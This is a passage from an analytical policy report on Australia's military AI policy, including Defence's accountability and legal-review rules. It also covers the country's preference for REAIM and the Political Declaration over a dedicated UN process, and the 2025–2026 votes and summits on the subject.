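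According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies here. The commander must still act reasonably and follow the IHL rules on attacks, but there is no procedure for meeting those obligations in 90 seconds with another country's software. The article suggests that operators read out the model's name, its confidence score and the origin of its data before a commander decides. It also recommends that Defence specify when an update to a decision-support tool should trigger a new Article 36 review.

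A defence industry executive has the opposite worry in The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026). The executive's company works on electronic warfare systems that learn in the field, for example to jam the control links of unfamiliar drones. Under the Policy Settings, the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs "must be traceable". The executive says that this is unachievable for software that changes by the hour, and that personal accountability will discourage officials from fielding it. The article proposes that accountability rest on rigorous testing and well-designed supervision instead.

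The author has a commercial interest but identifies a real ambiguity, because Defence's policy does not define "traceable". If the word means that engineers must explain every step inside a large model, the rule could exclude much of modern AI. If it means that the jammer must log the signals it detected and its responses, most systems could comply. The requirement for proportionate controls does allow lighter controls on a jammer than on a missile, although jamming can also cut off civilian communications. It is even harder to decide when to repeat a legal review if a jammer rewrites its own responses every hour.

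Defence does not appear to have answered these critics in public. The closest thing to a response is an August 2026 podcast, Defence Connect's *From hardware to algorithms*, on how Defence is adopting AI "without surrendering human accountability", but it is not a reply to their specific points. The debate is also under way in the Army's own publications. The Army's research centre has published a special journal issue in which the editors, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, ask in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* whether existing technical safeguards are sufficient. The issue includes articles on testing, procurement and Article 36 reviews over a system's whole life.

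## Why does Australia prefer REAIM and the Political Declaration, and has that choice held up?

In the tenth paragraph of its submission, Australia recommends where states should discuss military AI. It calls REAIM and the Political Declaration "preeminent forums" that set future directions and let states share lessons and benefit from the expertise of "all sectors present". Companies, academics and campaigners take part in REAIM alongside governments. Australia doesn't want the discussion to expand so much that it becomes "inaccessible and diffuse".

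Australia also accepts one UN forum, the General Assembly's First Committee. But it doesn't mention the recommendation at the end of the UN Secretary-General's report two months earlier, which urged states to take "concrete steps" towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The First Committee is not such a process, because it covers all of disarmament in a session of about five weeks. In 2026 the session ran from 5 October to 6 November, according to UNODA's *General Assembly First Committee eighty first session 2026*.

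### What did the members agree to?

The Call to Action from the 2023 summit in The Hague is very general. Governments agreed that people remain responsible for the decisions they take with AI, and invited one another to draw up national strategies. They warned that armed forces could fall behind if they adopted AI too slowly, or do accidental harm if they adopted it without enough testing. The United States and China both joined.

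The 2024 Blueprint for Action, from Seoul, is more practical. Its supporters agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, that people must stay appropriately involved, and that personnel should be able to understand and trace a system's outputs. They also backed testing protocols, legal review procedures and national oversight. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States but not China. Australia endorsed both documents, and the EU told the UN that all its members had too.

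The United States drew up the Political Declaration separately. The final version, from November 2023, lists ten measures for armed forces, including legal reviews, training, rigorous testing and safeguards against failure. Endorsing states also promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the measures. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Australia but not China or Russia.

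None of these documents is binding. No inspector checks whether a state keeps its commitments, and a state that breaks them risks little more than criticism. A government can still give its commitments force at home by turning them into instructions. The Australian Department of Defence says its Policy Settings "implement" Australia's commitments under all three documents. Defence personnel must follow the policy, although the department can amend it.

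### How much has Australia implemented?

| Subject | Political Declaration | Blueprint for Action | Australia's submission | Policy Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Rigorous testing for well-defined uses throughout a system's life; further checks if it keeps learning | Support for testing protocols and continuous monitoring | Test and evaluation for all defence technologies | "Robust" test and evaluation, ongoing assurance, reliable performance in well-defined uses |
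| Legal review | Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews | Encouragement of effective review procedures | Review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare | Early legal advice on whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary |
| Accountability | Human chain of command; senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Humans responsible, never machines | Not discussed | An identifiable official at every stage, with documented handovers |
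| Switching systems off | Safeguards against failure, for example the ability to deactivate a system | Safeguards against malfunctions | Not discussed | "Provisions for the risk of failure", but no explicit rule |

Australia's existing duties on legal review were stricter than its new promises. Article 36 makes reviews compulsory, whereas the Political Declaration mentions them only as an example of an appropriate step. The Policy Settings add the most on accountability, which Australia's submission does not mention.

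Neither Australian document explicitly requires that operators be able to switch a system off. Suppose a drone that hunts armoured vehicles starts to follow a school bus. A stop command works only if it reaches the drone, and an enemy can block it by jamming the radio link. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact should land, return or carry on. Defence may well settle this case by case, since an Accountable Officer must ensure that each system has an appropriate control model. But outsiders can't tell from the policy whether any weapon must have a stop function.

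This omission doesn't breach the Political Declaration, which gives deactivation as an example of a safeguard but doesn't require it. A state could choose another safeguard, such as software that confines a drone to a fixed area.

Defence's policy has two smaller gaps. Endorsing states agreed that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI. Defence gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers, but sets no minimum rank for those overseeing dangerous systems. Endorsing states also agreed to check that a system that keeps learning has not lost critical safety features. Defence's requirement for ongoing assurance covers this in principle, but the policy has no specific rule for such systems.

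So "implement" is a fair word for what Australia has done on accountability and legal review. On testing, Defence has mostly restated the commitment as an instruction to its staff and has not published a method for meeting it.

### Would a smaller forum get more done?

The best argument for Australia's preference is that willing states can work out practical details without waiting for the least willing. At least one state told the UN that any process there should work by consensus, which would let a single government hold it up. AP reported that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome of the CCW talks in this way.

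Expertise is another point in favour of REAIM. Diplomats alone are unlikely to write good guidance on testing a neural network. The Secretary-General noted that the private sector largely drives innovation in AI, and that much of the expertise is outside government. The EU called REAIM's mix of participants a "promising approach" in its reply to the UN.

Australia's worry that talks are spread across too many forums is also reasonable. The United Nations report lists seven state-led initiatives. States also suggested discussing military AI in the Conference on Disarmament, the Disarmament Commission, the First Committee, the Security Council and a new working group. A foreign ministry with two disarmament specialists could not follow all these discussions. Bruun and colleagues found AI on the agendas of many intergovernmental forums inside and outside the UN in 2025.

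But REAIM and the Political Declaration are two of the seven initiatives, so the complaint that such efforts cause fragmentation and leave out some states' views applies to them too. A single UN process might reduce how many meetings a small ministry has to follow, if it replaced some of the others. Australia does not explain in its submission why a dedicated process would make the talks more diffuse.

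The best argument for the Secretary-General's proposal is that every state could take part. A state can suffer from military AI without owning any, for instance if a neighbour's targeting software fails or an armed group obtains the technology. REAIM's organisers tried to include more states through regional consultations in 2024 in Chile, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Türkiye, but speaking at a consultation doesn't necessarily give a government a say in the final text.

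The Secretary-General also addressed expertise, pointing out that the General Assembly had already set up inclusive processes on other emerging technologies, with contributions from companies, scientists and civil society. If a UN process on military AI worked the same way, Australia could have both expertise and universal membership.

Australia's choice of forums suits its submission, which is mainly about problems that a state can manage at home, but is less suited to the risks that the submission leaves out. Australia gains from testing its own software properly, whatever China does, so a forum of like-minded states can make progress on testing. But escalation involves at least two sides, and a hotline between Australia and Spain would not help if Australian and Chinese drones collided in the South China Sea.

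### The United States changes its vote

The case for the two forums Australia prefers also depended on the participation of the United States, which had sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution too. Australia may have hoped that voluntary forums would keep its main ally involved, though it doesn't give this as a reason.

In November 2025 the Netherlands presented a successor to that resolution in the First Committee. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate said the conversation about military AI had "only grown in relevance" over the year. The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December, by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations.

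The United States voted against the resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Australia did not vote against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US objection that the resolution could start states down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Eight more states voted yes than in 2024, so the American reversal did not bring a wider loss of support.

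The resolution was a much smaller step than the Secretary-General had recommended. According to UNODA, it provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, with no mandate to negotiate rules, and a "written factual summary" for the First Committee's next session. Australia could support this without abandoning its position, because the results would go to a forum it had already accepted.

It is unclear whether the Political Declaration still works as a forum. Endorsing states held a first plenary meeting in the United States in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. It is hard to establish whether those groups have continued to meet since the change of government in Washington in January 2025. Even if they have stopped, the Declaration's measures remain useful as a checklist for Defence. But Australia recommended the Declaration as a place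 to set future directions and share lessons, which states can't do without meeting.

### Fewer states, but more detail, in A Coruña

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Pathways to Action, the outcome document of the February 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain. The document is voluntary and comes from outside the UN, so an objection to global governance through the UN doesn't fully explain the American refusal.

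Australia was one of 35 states that had endorsed the text by the end of the summit. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, still well short of the roughly 60 that joined the Blueprint. The losses extend beyond the great powers to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, which are missing from the Spanish list although all EU members had endorsed the two earlier documents.

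The list's coverage of Australia's region also looks thin. Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea are on it, but India, Indonesia, New Zealand and all Pacific island states are absent. More than 60% of the endorsers are European. Of the nuclear-armed states, only France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom joined.

The content of REAIM's recommendations counts in its favour. REAIM (2026) recommends that states link each system to defined uses for which they have tested and validated it, and certify systems where appropriate. Under that recommendation, a force would need fresh evidence before it used the recognition program tested on a range full of tanks in a district full of civilian trucks. Other recommendations cover audit trails, incident reports, investigations after operations, and risk assessments that states update as systems and conditions change.

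The Pathways also cover several risks that Australia omitted in August 2025, including miscalculation, loss of control and escalation. They state that decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that states should take account of operators' training and fatigue. They mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and warn that fast advances may outpace methods of assurance. By endorsing the Pathways, Australia took positions it had not taken in its submission, so REAIM did some of what Australia valued it for.

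Much of the wording is weak, however. States should "consider" arrangements for communicating in a crisis and should share information "where consistent with national security". The text mentions loss of control but has no clause on switching systems off. The older Political Declaration is more specific about this.

Defence published its Policy Settings the month after the summit, but listed only the 2023 and 2024 documents among the international commitments it was implementing, probably because the policy is dated 2025. Defence already has measures similar to some of the new recommendations, such as identifiable officials, documented handovers and reviews after incidents. It could go further by requiring an audit trail for each system and naming a single official to coordinate responsible AI, as the Pathways encourage states to do.

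Most of REAIM's supporters evidently saw no need to choose between the summits and the UN. In the Pathways, the endorsing states describe REAIM as a place to develop ideas that "complement and reinforce" parallel efforts. They take note of both General Assembly resolutions and of the Secretary-General's report, "particularly States' contributions included therein", though Australia's is not among them. Of the 22 original sponsors of the 2024 resolution, all but Brazil and the United States are on the Spanish list.

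### The UN holds its own talks

The Geneva exchanges on 15–17 June 2026 were the first UN gathering devoted to military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Government and academic experts described uses such as the American Maven system, which helped identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants feared that hurried decisions would lead to escalation and civilian deaths.

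Participants discussed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but most thought more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do next. Klare doesn't report what Australia said or whether it supported a longer process.

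The Geneva meeting supports part of Australia's argument. Three days of talks among a wide range of states produced no shared standard, whereas the states in A Coruña had at least agreed on a detailed list of practices. The UN also didn't bring the United States back. But it reaches governments that REAIM does not. Russia argued its case in Geneva, and both Russia and China had sent views for the Secretary-General's report. Even vague talks with them may do more to prevent escalation than a detailed agreement among states that are unlikely to fight one another.

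Australia's description of REAIM and the Political Declaration as "preeminent" was therefore easier to defend in August 2025 than it is now. REAIM still produces useful guidance, but for a smaller group. The Political Declaration has lost much of its value as a meeting place if the United States, its sponsor, has lost interest. The First Committee, which Australia mentioned last, has become more important because most states still support its work on military AI.

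That work continued in autumn 2026. On 21 October, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the UN was launching an initiative in response to fears about the technology's threat to humanity. It is not yet clear whether this is the dedicated process that the Secretary-General wanted, what the First Committee decided on military AI that autumn, or how Australia voted. The committee's 29 October vote was on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons, which 163 states supported, according to Stop Killer Robots. Backing another round of informal exchanges on military AI would be consistent with Australia's 2025 recommendation, but backing a standing UN process would go beyond it.
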